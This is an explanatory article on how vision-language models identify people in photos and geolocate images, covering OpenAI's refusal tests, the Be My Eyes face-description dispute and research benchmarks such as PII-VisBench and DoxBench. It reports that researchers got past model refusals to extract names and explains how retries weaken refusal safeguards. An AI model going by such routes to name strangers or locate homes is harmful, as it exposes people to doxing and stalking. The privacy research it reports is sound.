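# Identification of people from photos by vision-language models

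## 2023: OpenAI names the risk and tests its model with blind users

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. A user can show it a photo of a stranger and ask who that is, and sometimes the model can answer, either because it has learned the face or because something else in the picture reveals the name. This is usually called person identification. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described the risk in its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety document published on 25 September 2023 to accompany the wide release of GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. By then OpenAI had got the model to refuse nearly all requests to name people. It had also spent six months hearing from blind testers, many of whom wanted the model to tell them more about the people around them.

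Such requests come up in ordinary use. OpenAI sampled prompts from a separate trial with over a thousand testers, and 20% of them asked for a general explanation or description of an image, in words like "what", "where" or "who is this?" (The share asking for a name must be smaller than that, and OpenAI doesn't give it.)

### How a model arrives at a name

OpenAI first trained GPT-4V to predict the next word in a large collection of text and images, mostly from the internet. Photos of famous people on the web tend to have captions. A model trained on many photos that pair the same face and name learns to associate the two, as it does with the Eiffel Tower and its name, without anyone compiling a list of faces. The association is stored in the model's numerical weights, mixed in with everything else it learned.

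In an interview carried by the Deccan Herald in the summer of 2023, Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said the model could identify mainly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It recognised Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but not other people who worked there. This is roughly what one would expect if recognition depends on the number of captioned photos of a person, though Agarwal was giving a rule of thumb and no measurements.

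A model can also get a name from the rest of the picture. The person may be wearing a name badge or a football shirt with a surname across the back, or standing under a banner that announces the speaker. The model can then identify them without recognizing their face, by reading the text or combining several hints with general knowledge. So a model that is unlikely to recognize the face of someone with only three photos online can still name them if they are wearing a badge.

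A face recognition system, by contrast, is dedicated software that turns a face into a list of numbers, called a faceprint. Two photos of the same person give similar faceprints, so the software can compare a new faceprint with a stored collection and return the closest matches. One stored photo can be enough, and the person doesn't have to be famous. The Cook County State's Attorney's *Data Privacy Alert* (2024), a consumer warning from prosecutors in Illinois, describes how a user of the face search engine PimEyes could photograph someone in a courthouse, upload the picture, and get back photos and links that reveal who the person is. Agarwal conceded that GPT-4V was much less comprehensive than PimEyes or its competitor Clearview AI.

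A vision-language model's mistakes are also harder to check than a face search engine's. The search engine shows the matching photo, so the user can see whether the match is wrong, while the model only gives a name in a confident sentence. Agarwal expected wrong names to be most common for people "on the threshold of being famous", and said that a photo of one well-known technology executive might bring up the name of another.

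Face verification means deciding whether two face images show the same person, which doesn't require a name. Face description means saying what a person looks like without saying who they are. The argument with blind users in 2023 was mostly about face description.

### The Be My Eyes pilot

Be My Eyes is a Danish startup that has worked since 2012 to connect blind and low-vision people with sighted volunteers, who help with tasks such as identifying a product or finding the way through an airport. OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*, an article about the partnership, describes the aim as an AI assistant with the same level of understanding as a human volunteer. This standard is demanding for faces, because a volunteer looking at a family photo will readily describe the people in it and will probably mention if one of them is the president.

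A few employees began testing in early February 2023. From March to early August, nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers used the tool, later named Be My AI, and by September the group had grown to 16,000. According to OpenAI, they requested 25,000 descriptions a day, or about one and a half each.

One early tester was Jonathan Mosen, who is blind and runs an employment agency from Wellington, New Zealand. He used the tool in a hotel bathroom to tell the shampoo from the conditioner, and was delighted with it. That summer, the app stopped giving him information about people's faces and told him that it had obscured them for privacy. Mosen objected that he should have the same access to information as a sighted person. Microsoft was doing something similar in its Bing chatbot, which used the same technology, and some users who uploaded photos got a message that a "privacy blur" was hiding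 faces.

On 4 September, Be My Eyes changed its terms. In its summary of the changes, the company told users that by submitting a photo of themselves or others, they consented to processing that some jurisdictions might consider biometric scanning (Be My Eyes, 2023). But within about two weeks, the app had gone from blurring faces to rejecting whole photos because they contained a face.

Testers reported mixed results in the comments under AppleVis' *Introducing Be My Eyes' Virtual Volunteer* (2023), a podcast page on a website for blind users of Apple products. One had a friend in Canada who could still get some photos described. Another switched off location services and tried a VPN, but the same images were blocked. A woman found that the app wouldn't describe a funnel cake, apparently because she was in the photo holding it. She and her boyfriend, who is also blind, had been sending each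 other selfies and having the app describe them, and she wrote that losing this felt like having her eyes gouged out.

Be My Eyes responded on 18 September with a post, *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), which distinguished identifying faces from describing them. The block had treated the two alike. The company wrote that identifying faces raised complicated legal issues that would take longer to resolve. Its users lacked basic descriptions, and without them they had trouble checking their own appearance or enjoying family photos. Be My Eyes sided with its users and promised to keep working on the problem with OpenAI, but warned that it might not be able to restore face descriptions fully in the short term.

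The descriptions came back the next day. David Redmond, who wrote about the episode for the charity Vision Ireland, noted that the company had updated its privacy policy that morning. He asked its chief executive what had happened, but was told only that the feature was currently working. The day before, a tester on AppleVis who said he knew some of the people involved had written that the companies planned to block descriptions in places where the law was a problem and restore them everywhere else. The app's later behaviour in Illinois fits that account, although neither company confirmed it at the time.

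A week later, OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was designing safeguards that would let Be My Eyes describe people's faces and features without naming anyone. It added that it hoped someday to find a way for blind people to identify others "just like sighted people do".

### Why anyone would withhold a description

The testers argued that a sighted person gets all this information just by looking around, and OpenAI acknowledged this. One man on AppleVis who had just got married found that the app had blocked his wedding photos, so he couldn't join in when his family talked about them.

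The reasons on the other side are more mixed, and one of them is consent. The people in a blind user's photos haven't agreed to have software analyse their faces, and some places legally require their consent. Illinois has had a Biometric Information Privacy Act since 2008, and according to the Deccan Herald report, companies need people's consent in Illinois and Europe to use biometric information, including faceprints. Redmond compared the problem to a taxi driver who objects to a guide dog. Society decided long ago that the passenger's right comes first, but he thought it hadn't yet decided about faces.

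Another reason is that descriptions can be wrong or biased, and a blind user would have trouble noticing. When OpenAI's outside testers asked an early version of GPT-4V to give advice to a woman in a picture, its answer focused on her body weight. OpenAI then had the model refuse most questions about sensitive traits, such as age and race, along with what it calls ungrounded inferences, meaning conclusions that nothing in the image supports. These refusals deny blind users some information that a human volunteer would happily give, such as that someone looks about forty. Concern about the descriptions has continued since the pilot. In *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the psychologist Helena Lewis-Smith warns that blind people can now measure themselves against what an AI "might consider the perfect version of them".

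The third reason seems the hardest to answer, and it concerns the model more than the descriptions themselves. The same system that describes faces can also name some of them, so a company that allows descriptions relies on the model's refusals to prevent identification. Redmond reported that the app once gave him a person's name when he hadn't asked for it. "It's not designed for this," he wrote of face recognition, but he had no doubt that it recognised faces.

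Users can also identify people from a description alone. The newly married man had lost his sight fairly recently and remembered what his relatives looked like. When the model described a family photo from the day before the wedding without naming anyone, he could work out who every person in it was. This was harmless, but it shows that withholding names doesn't keep people anonymous when the user already knows enough to supply them.

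OpenAI's 2023 announcement of image input for ChatGPT, which AI Singapore reprinted as OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2024), describes technical measures to limit ChatGPT's ability to "make direct statements about people". OpenAI gave two reasons for the limits: the model is not always accurate, and such systems should respect privacy. The announcement also reports that Be My Eyes users wanted to talk about photos that happened to have someone in them, for instance when a face appears on the television while they are trying to work out the remote control.

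### What the app tells users about faces now

The compromise was still in place in August 2026, when Be My Eyes told users on its help page, *Using Be My AI*, that the tool can describe pictures containing faces but can't identify the people in them or give detailed information about them. In Illinois, the tool doesn't describe faces at all. The company says it believes its descriptions are legal under the Illinois act, which it calls outdated. But it also says that lawsuits under the act have cost other companies hundreds of millions of dollars, and that it doesn't want to risk the service for everyone else. The explanation refers to a "15-year old law", so it must date from about 2023, and nobody seems to have found a way around the problem since.

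Courts have moved somewhat in the company's direction. *Identifiable to Whom?* (Ferrero, 2025) recounts that a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against Meta under the Illinois act because the face scan could not be used to identify the man who sued. But the ruling depended on what the scan could do, so it isn't clear that it would protect a company whose model can recognise celebrities but declines to name them.

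Meanwhile, Be My Eyes has made its users responsible for obtaining consent. Under its *Terms of Service* (2026), anyone who intentionally submits a photo of other people guarantees that each of them has agreed, where the law requires it, to processing that might count as biometric scanning. Users who lack that permission agree not to upload the faces. A user could perhaps get permission from friends at a dinner, but it is hard to see how a blind person who wants to know who is standing around in a station could get it from everyone there. Identifying people in a station was one of the uses testers had asked for in 2023.

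The DeepLearning.AI article lists other products that do identify specific faces for visually impaired wearers, including Envision's glasses and Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. Meta later planned to launch face recognition at a conference for the blind.

### OpenAI's identification test

OpenAI tested how well the refusals worked by measuring the refusal rate, which is the share of test requests that the model declines, and accuracy, which is how often it gives the right answer. In the card's tests, the model had to pick that answer from five options.

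For public figures, OpenAI used existing research datasets of photos of celebrities (CelebA and Celebrity Faces in the Wild) and members of the US Congress. For people it called semi-private and private, it used photos of employees. OpenAI counts both asking who someone is and asking whether two photos show the same person as identity requests, so the rule also covers face verification.

OpenAI reports that it could steer the model to refuse these requests more than 98% of the time, and reduce its accuracy to 0%. If the model behaves with users as it did in the test, fewer than 2% of these requests will get a response other than a refusal. If accuracy really is zero, none of those responses will contain the right name. Some may be vague, and some may name the wrong person, which can cause harm if the user believes it.

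The model scores 0% because it refuses to answer, so the score is weak evidence of whether it can recognise people. Random guessing among five options would be right 20% of the time, so a model that recognised no one but answered anyway would score well above zero. (Guessing on the 2% of requests it didn't refuse would add only 0.4 percentage points, which could disappear in rounding.) In an appendix, OpenAI separately charts the ability it was suppressing, testing whether the model can pick out a person given a reference photo and whether it can name prominent celebrities and politicians from a single image.

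In the text of the card, OpenAI doesn't give separate refusal rates for public and private people or say how many images it tested. The headline figure could therefore hide a lower refusal rate for one group. Suppose a test had 1,000 requests, 100 of them about private people, and all 20 failures were among those 100. The overall refusal rate would be 98%, but the rate for private people would be only 80%. Nothing suggests that the real results looked like this, but the published figures don't rule it out.

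Employees are also an odd stand-in for the general public. According to Agarwal, the model didn't recognise OpenAI's staff, apart from Altman, so it had almost no correct names to withhold on those photos. That part of the test can show whether the model refuses to identify a face it doesn't recognise, but not how it responds to someone it might partly recognise, such as a local politician or a minor YouTuber.

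The test also focuses on faces, since collections of celebrity portraits contain few contextual clues such as name badges. OpenAI reports no test of how often the model would infer a name from the surroundings. The closest test in the card is of geolocation, or working out where a photo was taken, and the model generally could not narrow the location beyond the city.

OpenAI describes no training data for the model's refusals to identify people, though it does for other kinds of refusal. For requests about illegal acts, it took harmful text prompts, replaced key words with pictures, and added the results to the training data. For ungrounded inferences, such as reading a personality type off a face, it used examples collected by its outside testers, and the model then refused 100% of such requests in internal tests. The identity refusals may come from training that OpenAI chose not to describe,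 or from a filter outside the model, like the blurring that Mosen encountered. Knowing which would help in estimating how easily a user could get past them. OpenAI called its refusals about people "fairly broad but imperfect".

OpenAI was also unsure that refusing everything was right. At the end of the card, it asks whether models should identify public figures "such as Alan Turing" from their images. Turing, the British mathematician and codebreaker, died in 1954 and his portrait appears in many textbooks, so it is unclear whose privacy a refusal would protect. But a rule for public figures requires someone to decide who counts as one, and the model is least reliable on borderline cases. Agarwal mentioned that Google's celebrity recognition tool already named well-known people by default and let them opt out. OpenAI was considering the same approach.

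In the card, OpenAI also asks whether blind people should get special treatment here. It cites, among other works, *Privacy in Context*, in which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that sharing information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone gave it, a view she calls contextual integrity. On that view, it matters who is asking and where. People at a conference wear name badges so that others in the room can read them, and a model that reads one aloud to a blind attendee serves that purpose. A stranger who found a photo of the badge online a year later could ask the same model to read it, and the request would look identical.

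## 2024 to 2026: which faces models know and when they refuse to name them

When a vision-language model refuses to name the person in a photo, the user can't tell whether it can't recognize the face or is withholding the name. OpenAI's 2023 test measured a 98% refusal rate but didn't distinguish between the two. If the refusal ever fails, a model that learned the face may give the person's real name, while one that didn't can only guess or make one up.

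### Counting the names in CLIP

One way to study the ability to recognize faces separately from refusal is to test a model that can't refuse. CLIP only scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Developers build it into some vision-language models and use it to assemble training data for others. Like GPT-4V, it learns from captioned images on the web.

Dominik Hintersdorf and colleagues had already shown how to check whether CLIP knows a person, given their photos and name. In *Multi-modal Identity Extraction* (ICCV 2025), Webster and Furon tried to recover the name from photos alone.

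Webster and Furon's main method needs several photos of one person and a long list of candidate names. For each photo, CLIP scores how well the image matches the caption "A photo of John Doe", with each candidate name replacing "John Doe". If CLIP has learned the face, the same name should score highest for many of the photos; otherwise, the top-scoring names should vary widely. The method accepts the most frequent top-scoring name only if its share of the photos, f₁, divided by the runner-up's share, f₂, is above a chosen threshold, and otherwise gives no answer.

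The rule compares the top name with the runner-up because most wrong answers came when the two were close, typically when the people shared a first name or surname. On one version of CLIP, a simpler rule that used only f₁ could name 0.7% of the people with at most one answer in 200 wrong. Using the ratio raised this to 16%.

The test covered about 8,000 people from the VGGFace2 research collection, with several hundred photos each on average. Webster and Furon mixed the right names with roughly a million others, taken from Wikipedia's pages on living people. With the most revealing version of CLIP, they recovered about a third of the identities, or some 3,000 names, at an error rate below 0.5%. Allowing 5% errors raised the share to 47%. With only ten photos per person, the shares at those two error rates were 19% and 42%.

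Larger models didn't reliably reveal more names. At the strict error limit, one of the largest revealed under 1% of the names, while the smallest revealed 23%. At the 5% limit, the larger model revealed 39% and the smallest 42%, so the strict figure probably depends heavily on a few confident mistakes.

In this kind of test, CLIP may choose the right name without recognising the face if only a few names on the list fit the person's apparent ethnicity or gender. The collection that Hintersdorf's group used had about 500 people, mostly white American celebrities, and only 46 who weren't white. About a quarter of the people in VGGFace2 aren't white, and a list of a million varied names makes a lucky match much less likely. Webster and Furon don't report separate error rates by ethnicity or gender, so their results can't show whether CLIP recognises people from some groups better than others.

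These people also each have hundreds of photos in a research dataset, and the names of nearly 90% of them appear more than ten times in the captions of a large public training set. The results provide little evidence about people who rarely appear online.

### What GPT-4o knew

Webster and Furon then asked vision-language models to name people in photos without a list of names to choose from. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused simple requests, but researchers and hobbyists have got around such refusals. The models gave about ten names for each of 4,000 people, based on one photo per person. GPT-4o's guesses included the right name for 53% of the people, compared with 33% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 23% for Qwen2-72B and 8% for Pixtral-12B.

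Allowing ten guesses is a lenient test, and the lists contained many invented names, so Webster and Furon used CLIP to pick out the likely ones. When they required 95% of the names they kept to be correct, GPT-4o's share fell to 22% and Gemini's to 19%. So a list of guesses may well include the right name without the user knowing which one it is.

The pair also trained an ordinary language model to write captions that CLIP would score highly for a given person. The language model produced the right name for 9% to 13% of the people, in about 50 guesses each. For photos of John Kerry, the former US secretary of state, the early captions described other American politicians. Later captions in such runs usually gave the right profession and varied only in the name. This resembles the mix-ups between similar people that Agarwal predicted in 2023.

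### OpenAI's scores, and their disappearance

The 2023 system card did not make clear whether OpenAI's identity refusals came from training or from a separate filter. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) says that one of its safeguards is to teach its reasoning models, after the main training, to refuse requests to identify a person from an image. o3 and o4-mini could also crop images and search the web while working on an answer, which gave them more ways to find a name than GPT-4V had.

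On ordinary identification requests, o3, o4-mini and the older o1 all scored 1.00, meaning that they refused every time or, allowing for rounding, almost every time. On adversarial requests, which try to get past the refusal, o3 scored 0.95, o4-mini 0.88 and o1 0.77, so o3 failed 5 times in 100 and o1 failed 23 times in 100. OpenAI described the newer models as "approximately on par or better than o1", which understates the improvement on adversarial requests.

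OpenAI doesn't report how many requests these scores are based on, whose photos the requests contained, or whether the failures produced correct names. An attacker can also usually try again, so a score of 0.95 per request is weaker protection than it sounds. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would get past o3 at least once about 64% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because the same trick tends to fail repeatedly or work repeatedly.

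Three months later, the test was missing from OpenAI's image results. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced a new set of image tests covering hate, extremism, illicit activity, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content. In April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reused the set without illicit activity and attack planning, which OpenAI said it now measured elsewhere. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) kept the remaining four categories in July. The image section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, again uses the ChatGPT agent tests and has no score for identifying people.

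OpenAI may still run the identification test internally. It has dropped other tests because its models had nearly perfect scores, which would explain retiring the ordinary requests but not the adversarial ones, where even o3 failed one time in 20. The agent card gives a score for refusing privacy-invasive tasks (98.5%), but OpenAI doesn't mention photos there. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these image tests whether OpenAI's 2026 models are better or worse than o3 at withholding names.

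### Who would name Barack Obama?

In July 2025, a programmer sent six models a photo of Barack Obama from the 2008 presidential campaign and asked them to name every notable person in it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL all named him. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't help. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 described a person speaking in what looked like a library or bookshop. Further attempts showed that both models could recognise him.

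None of the six models named the programmer from his profile picture, even though an image search for his name returns that picture. Gemini, Llama and Qwen did not identify anyone notable in it. Mistral's model responded that it couldn't identify people in images, although it had just identified Obama. It seems not to have known the programmer's face, but its answer looked like a refusal.

The models that did answer were sometimes wrong. Given a photo of Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, Mistral's model named her as Sheryl Sandberg, a former Meta executive who often appeared in photos with him. The hardest picture was a poster for a new *Fantastic Four* film, released after Gemini's training data ended. Llama mostly guessed the cast of an older film. Gemini named all four actors in the correct order from left to right. A cast announcement made a year earlier may have helped it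 name them, but a cast list wouldn't have shown their order on the poster.

Four photos show that the companies had different policies, but they are too few to estimate how often any model refuses. The models are also dated, as OpenAI alone has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Google's approach may already have been changing at the time, because Gemini 1.5 Pro had refused Webster and Furon's simple requests for names, while Gemini 2.5 Flash readily named Obama. Webster and Furon also note that when someone uploaded a face to Google's reverse image search, it usually showed a notice that results for people were limited.

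They also quote a 2024 Anthropic rule that "Claude never identifies or names any humans in the image" if it contains a face, and that Claude shouldn't imply that it recognises the person. This makes a refusal deliberately uninformative. A model that said "I know who this is but can't tell you" for some photos and "I don't know" for others would reveal which strangers were well known. The drawback is that a user gets the same answer for a former president as for a neighbour, and may wrongly conclude that the model recognises neither.

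OpenAI's written rules are less direct about naming people. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using its services for facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and for real-time remote biometric identification in public places. They also prohibit inferring sensitive attributes from biometric data and compiling other people's private information without permission. Asking a model to name the actor in a still from a film doesn't obviously break any of these rules.

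OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to withhold private or sensitive information about people even if it is available online. For public figures, they should provide information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm, such as the phone number of a mayor's office. The privacy section has no rule on naming people in photos. Obama's name on a photo of him giving a speech would seem to qualify as generally public, so GPT-4.1's refusal looks stricter than this principle requires. (OpenAI does warn that the public version may leave out details.)

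The document also lets models reformat private information that the user has supplied, such as by turning an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. By that logic, copying a name from a badge in a photo would be easier to justify than recalling a name from a face, because the user's photo already contains the name on the badge.

These differences extend beyond faces. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026) compared the terms of service of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025 and found that the usage restrictions varied substantially in how strict and specific they were.

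### Do models protect obscure people more?

Being named in a photo may harm a private person much more than a celebrity. In *PII-VisBench*, Shahariar, Al Nazi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models treat the two differently. They gathered images of 200 subjects, 50 in each of four bands of online visibility, and asked for 20 pieces of personal information about each. These ranged from name, age and eye colour to home address, medical conditions and US Social Security number. They put the resulting 4,000 questions to 18 open models, which anyone can download and run.

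The researchers sorted the famous and moderately known people by the number of search results for their names. For the low band, they chose real faces that had few or no matches in Google's image search. The last band is AI-generated faces that don't belong to any real person.

| Online visibility | Questions refused | Unrefused answers containing personal data |
|---|---|---|
| High (globally known) | 60.6% | 9.10% |
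| Medium (such as regional celebrities and academics) | 62.4% | 8.86% |
| Low (real people, few or no image matches) | 69.0% | 5.34% |
| None (AI-generated faces) | 66.4% | 6.46% |

The last column excludes refusals. Multiplying it by the share of questions answered gives a rough overall rate of 3.6 disclosures per 100 questions for the most visible people and 1.7 for real people in the low band. The true averages are probably higher, since models that refuse less also tend to disclose more.

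The gap is widest for names. Models refused to name the most visible people 47% of the time and the low-visibility people 76% of the time. The models had probably never learned most of the obscure faces, so they usually had no name to withhold. Shahariar and colleagues suggest that what the models memorised about famous people overrides their safety training.

Any personal data a model gives about an AI-generated face must be made up, so these faces help to separate memory from invention. The older LLaVA 1.5 7B disclosed personal data in about 26% of its unrefused answers in every visibility band, including the AI-generated faces, so it evidently doesn't need to recognise anyone before supplying details. The small SmolVLM 2B disclosed data in 10% of its answers about the most visible people and 0.2% of those about AI-generated faces, which fits recall much better. In one example, GPT-5.1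 and Gemini 3 Pro refused to give the address of a person who didn't exist, while LLaVA 1.5 13B gave a specific one.

Nobody checked whether the disclosed information was correct, even for the real people. A wrong address could still send someone to a stranger's door, but it doesn't reveal where the person in the photo lives.

Refusal rates also varied widely between models. InternVL3 14B refused at least 94% of questions in every band, while LLaVA 1.5 7B refused about a third. Refusal rates did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Qwen3's rate rose from 51% with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) to 71% with 8 billion, then fell to 58% with 32 billion. Newer models were not always stricter either. InternVL3 8B refused slightly over 90% of questions, and its successor refused about 80%.

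Refusals were also hard to define. The researchers used three automatic judges, a search for set phrases and two AI models. For Qwen2.5 7B's answers about the most visible people, the judges put the refusal rate at 57%, 28% and 82%. The published rate, 56%, is their average. An answer such as "I can't tell from the image" might count as a refusal or not. Disagreement on this scale makes small differences between models unreliable. The broad pattern is more reliable, since 15 of the 18 models tended to refuse more as visibility fell.

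Refusals also depended on the kind of information requested. On average, the models refused 90% of requests for Social Security numbers and 80% for addresses, but only 40% of questions about race and 14% about gender. Shahariar and colleagues attribute the difference to a conflict between protecting privacy and the ordinary task of describing a picture.

### Taking people out of the training data

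Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model. An alternative is to keep the model from learning it by blurring faces in the training images. This was tried with DataComp, a large collection of captioned images used to train CLIP models, but it didn't work very well. When Webster and Furon allowed 5% errors, one of these models still yielded the names of 36% of the people tested.

Webster and Furon then altered the test photos to see what the model relied on. Cropping tightly to the face cut its success rate to 2%, and blurring the face while keeping the surroundings cut it to 0.25%. So the model seems to have needed both the face and its surroundings, perhaps including the hair. A model trained on unblurred images still succeeded 26% of the time with the tightly cropped face. They conclude that DataComp's blurring was probably too weak.

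OpenAI filters its training data to reduce personal information, but many famous faces evidently remain in it, since GPT-4o named so many of them. Removing every captioned photo of a public figure would be hard, and it would take away knowledge that people use for harmless things, such as asking about a historical portrait.

Safe-LLaVA, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes biometric details from a model's training data. Its accompanying test, PRISM, checks whether a model refuses direct questions about traits such as age, gender, race, eye colour and weight, and whether it reveals them in other answers. The aim is to prevent these disclosures without making the model less useful. Shahariar and colleagues point out that the work covers only such traits, not addresses, phone numbers or passport numbers.

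A model that had really stopped mentioning these traits unprompted would be safer to use on photos of strangers, but less useful to blind users who want descriptions.

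## 2025 and 2026: finding where a photo was taken

In 2023, GPT-4V could seldom narrow a photo's location further than the city. OpenAI found this somewhat reassuring because it reduced the chance that someone could find a person's exact location with the model alone. Newer models are much more precise. By October 2026, one of Google's cheaper models could place about a quarter of a worldwide set of ordinary outdoor photos within a kilometre of where they were taken, without any GPS data.

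### Why a place can expose a person

A location can be almost as identifying as a name. Only a few people live at any address, so someone who works out which house a photo shows has nearly identified the household and also knows where to find it.

Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, distinguish passing risks from lasting ones. A selfie in a café reveals where someone was at one moment, or perhaps where they go every morning, while a photo of a home reveals where a family lives, even if nobody is in the picture. *Doxing via the Lens* ranks photos that show both a recognisable person and that person's home as the most dangerous.

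They take their threshold for when a location is too precise from California's privacy law, which treats location data as sensitive if it places someone within 1,850 feet (564 metres). They describe the law's definition as covering data derived from a device, so it may not cover a model's guess from a picture.

People often overlook what is in the background of their photos. In 2019 a stalker found the Japanese singer Ena Matsuoka through a reflection in her eyes in a selfie. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, which the campaign group published in February 2026 with funding from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that most people don't know that AI tools can locate their photos without GPS data. The report also describes less direct harms that could follow, such as people becoming more cautious about speaking out or assembling, and social media platforms making money from locations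 they infer from users' pictures.

*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on four collections of images. The models did poorly on generic street-level pictures but reached 61% accuracy on the images they handled better. The research came from Privacy International's partner universities, and it suggests that Privacy International overstates the ability when it writes that models can now locate "any given photo" with striking speed and accuracy.

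### How a model narrows the search

A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers. When it is asked where a photo was taken, those steps are mostly picking out clues and matching them with facts about the world. Luo's group had three people check the written reasoning of several models, and they found this pattern in 98% of the samples.

Broad features of the scene, such as climate and terrain, suggest a region, though they may match many countries. Small local details, such as a shop sign found on only one street, can then identify the exact spot.

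Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, counted the clues in Gemini-3-Flash's correct answers. In answers that placed the photo only roughly, climate and vegetation each appeared 75% of the time, and terrain 48%. In answers that placed it within 1 km, signs appeared 69% of the time, small pieces of infrastructure 66% and architecture 56%.

A model's written reasoning may not accurately describe how it reached its answer, so hiding a clue and seeing what changes gives better evidence of what it used. Luo and colleagues gave o3 a photo of a church in Suzhou, China, which it located exactly. When they covered the church's steel cross, o3 could only name the city, relying on the skyline and a stretch of water. In other photos, covering one clue didn't stop o3 from finding the location, because it could combine the remaining clues.

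### The California test

To measure the risk, Luo's group built DoxBench, a set of 500 photos that they took on iPhones in and around six Californian cities. They posed for over a hundred of the photos. They then asked 13 models where each photo was taken, and asked 268 people with little or no geolocation experience the same question.

With one guess per photo, o3's median error was 5.46 km, and with three it was 2.73 km. The people's median error was 37.22 km.

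These medians leave out photos for which the model didn't give a usable address. o3 gave one for 81% of the photos when it had one guess and 88% when it had three. Leaving photos out can lower the median a lot. GPT-4o's median error was only 0.40 km, but it answered just 13% of the time, presumably when the place was easy to identify. The group also filtered out outliers, according to an appendix, so the models' typical errors were probably somewhat larger than the published ones.

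A fairer comparison counts every photo, including those that a model declined to locate. By that count, o3 placed 14.7% of the photos within 564 metres of their true location, GPT-5 17.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.7%, compared with 6.0% for untrained human guessers.

The models were less accurate on more sensitive photos. Their accuracy at this distance was about 11 percentage points lower for photos of homes than for photos of people in public places, and another 3 points lower for photos of people at home. Reflections were harder still, although o3 recognised the Century City district of Los Angeles from buildings reflected in a self-driving car's sensor.

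Letting a model search the web seems to help. On an extra set of 50 street scenes from across the United States, o3 located 8 photos to within 564 metres without tools and 17 with them, and its median error fell from 6.42 km to 1.09 km. The sample is small, but it suggests the main results understate what o3 could do in ChatGPT, where it has such tools.

### Ordinary photos from around the world

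California is a single, heavily photographed state, and a model that does well there may do worse elsewhere. Shi and colleagues therefore assembled 525 outdoor photos from six regions of the world, though 199 are from North America and only 39 from Africa. They removed photos that showed famous landmarks or directly revealed the location, first with software and then by eye.

| Model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Median error |
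|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 25.71% | 58.48% | 9.24 km |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.95% | 48.38% | 28.86 km |

Both are low-cost models, so these figures probably don't mark the limit of what was possible in 2026. But they come from a structured method that the researchers designed, which includes web searches. When the researchers simply asked GPT-5-mini for the location, it placed 7.6% of the photos within 1 km and 39% within 25 km. Someone who types a single question is thus less than half as likely to get within 1 km as someone who uses the full method.

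The full method cost about 18 cents per photo with Gemini-3-Flash and 12 cents with GPT-5-mini, so a thousand photos would cost less than $200 with either model. (Shi and colleagues give 17.3 and 11.7 cents, which match their total costs divided by 550 photos instead of 525.)

The results may partly reflect easy photos and memorization. The filter for revealing content doesn't seem to have been strict, since one of the paper's examples shows a ship next to the words "tall ship of California" and another shows a shopping centre with several legible shop names. All but 46 of the photos came from existing research collections, which the models may have seen in training.

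### Measuring what matters for privacy

Shi and colleagues call the share of photos that a model places within *r* kilometres Leakage@*r*:

Leakage@*r* = (photos with an error of at most *r* km) ÷ (all photos)

Gemini-3-Flash's Leakage@1km is therefore 25.71%. They also report GeoScore, which is modelled on the scoring in GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a street scene is. For an error of *d* kilometres,

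GeoScore = 5000 × exp(−*d* / 1492.7)

GeoScore suits a game that covers the whole world, but it is a poor measure of privacy risk. A perfect guess scores 5,000, an error of 1 km scores about 4,997, and an error of 25 km scores about 4,917. The last two scores differ by less than 2%, although the closer guess may point to someone's street while the other only suggests the city. Improving a guess from 2,500 km off to 1,500 km off adds nearly 900 points, although neither guess would help anyone find a house. The median scores for Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini, 4,968 and 4,896, are almost the same, even though GPT-5-mini's median error is three times as large.

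Luo's group avoids this problem by using a logarithmic measure. Its main term is log₂(*A* / π*ma*), where *A* is the Earth's land area, *m* the median error and *a* the mean error. This is roughly the number of times an answer halves the area left to search, so going from 2 km to 1 km counts as much as going from 2,000 km to 1,000 km. They multiply this term by the share of photos the model answers, then add a small term for the information in whether it answers. o3 scores about 16.3 bits and the human guessers 13.1. (The published numbers are 100 times larger, for easier comparison.) But the score doesn't show how often a model finds the right street, which Leakage@1km measures directly.

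### The case against refusing every time

According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), leading providers such as OpenAI use refusals as one way to limit geolocation. These refusals were inconsistent, since o3 gave a usable address for four out of five DoxBench photos.

Another remedy is a fixed limit on how much location detail a system may reveal. In *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (2024), Mendes, Chen and colleagues proposed letting whoever runs the system set that limit, for example allowing the city but not the street. Several of the same researchers later argued that this suits an organisation with clear privacy rules better than a public chatbot. Under a fixed limit, the chatbot would have to apply the same level of detail to a tourist landmark and a private garden.

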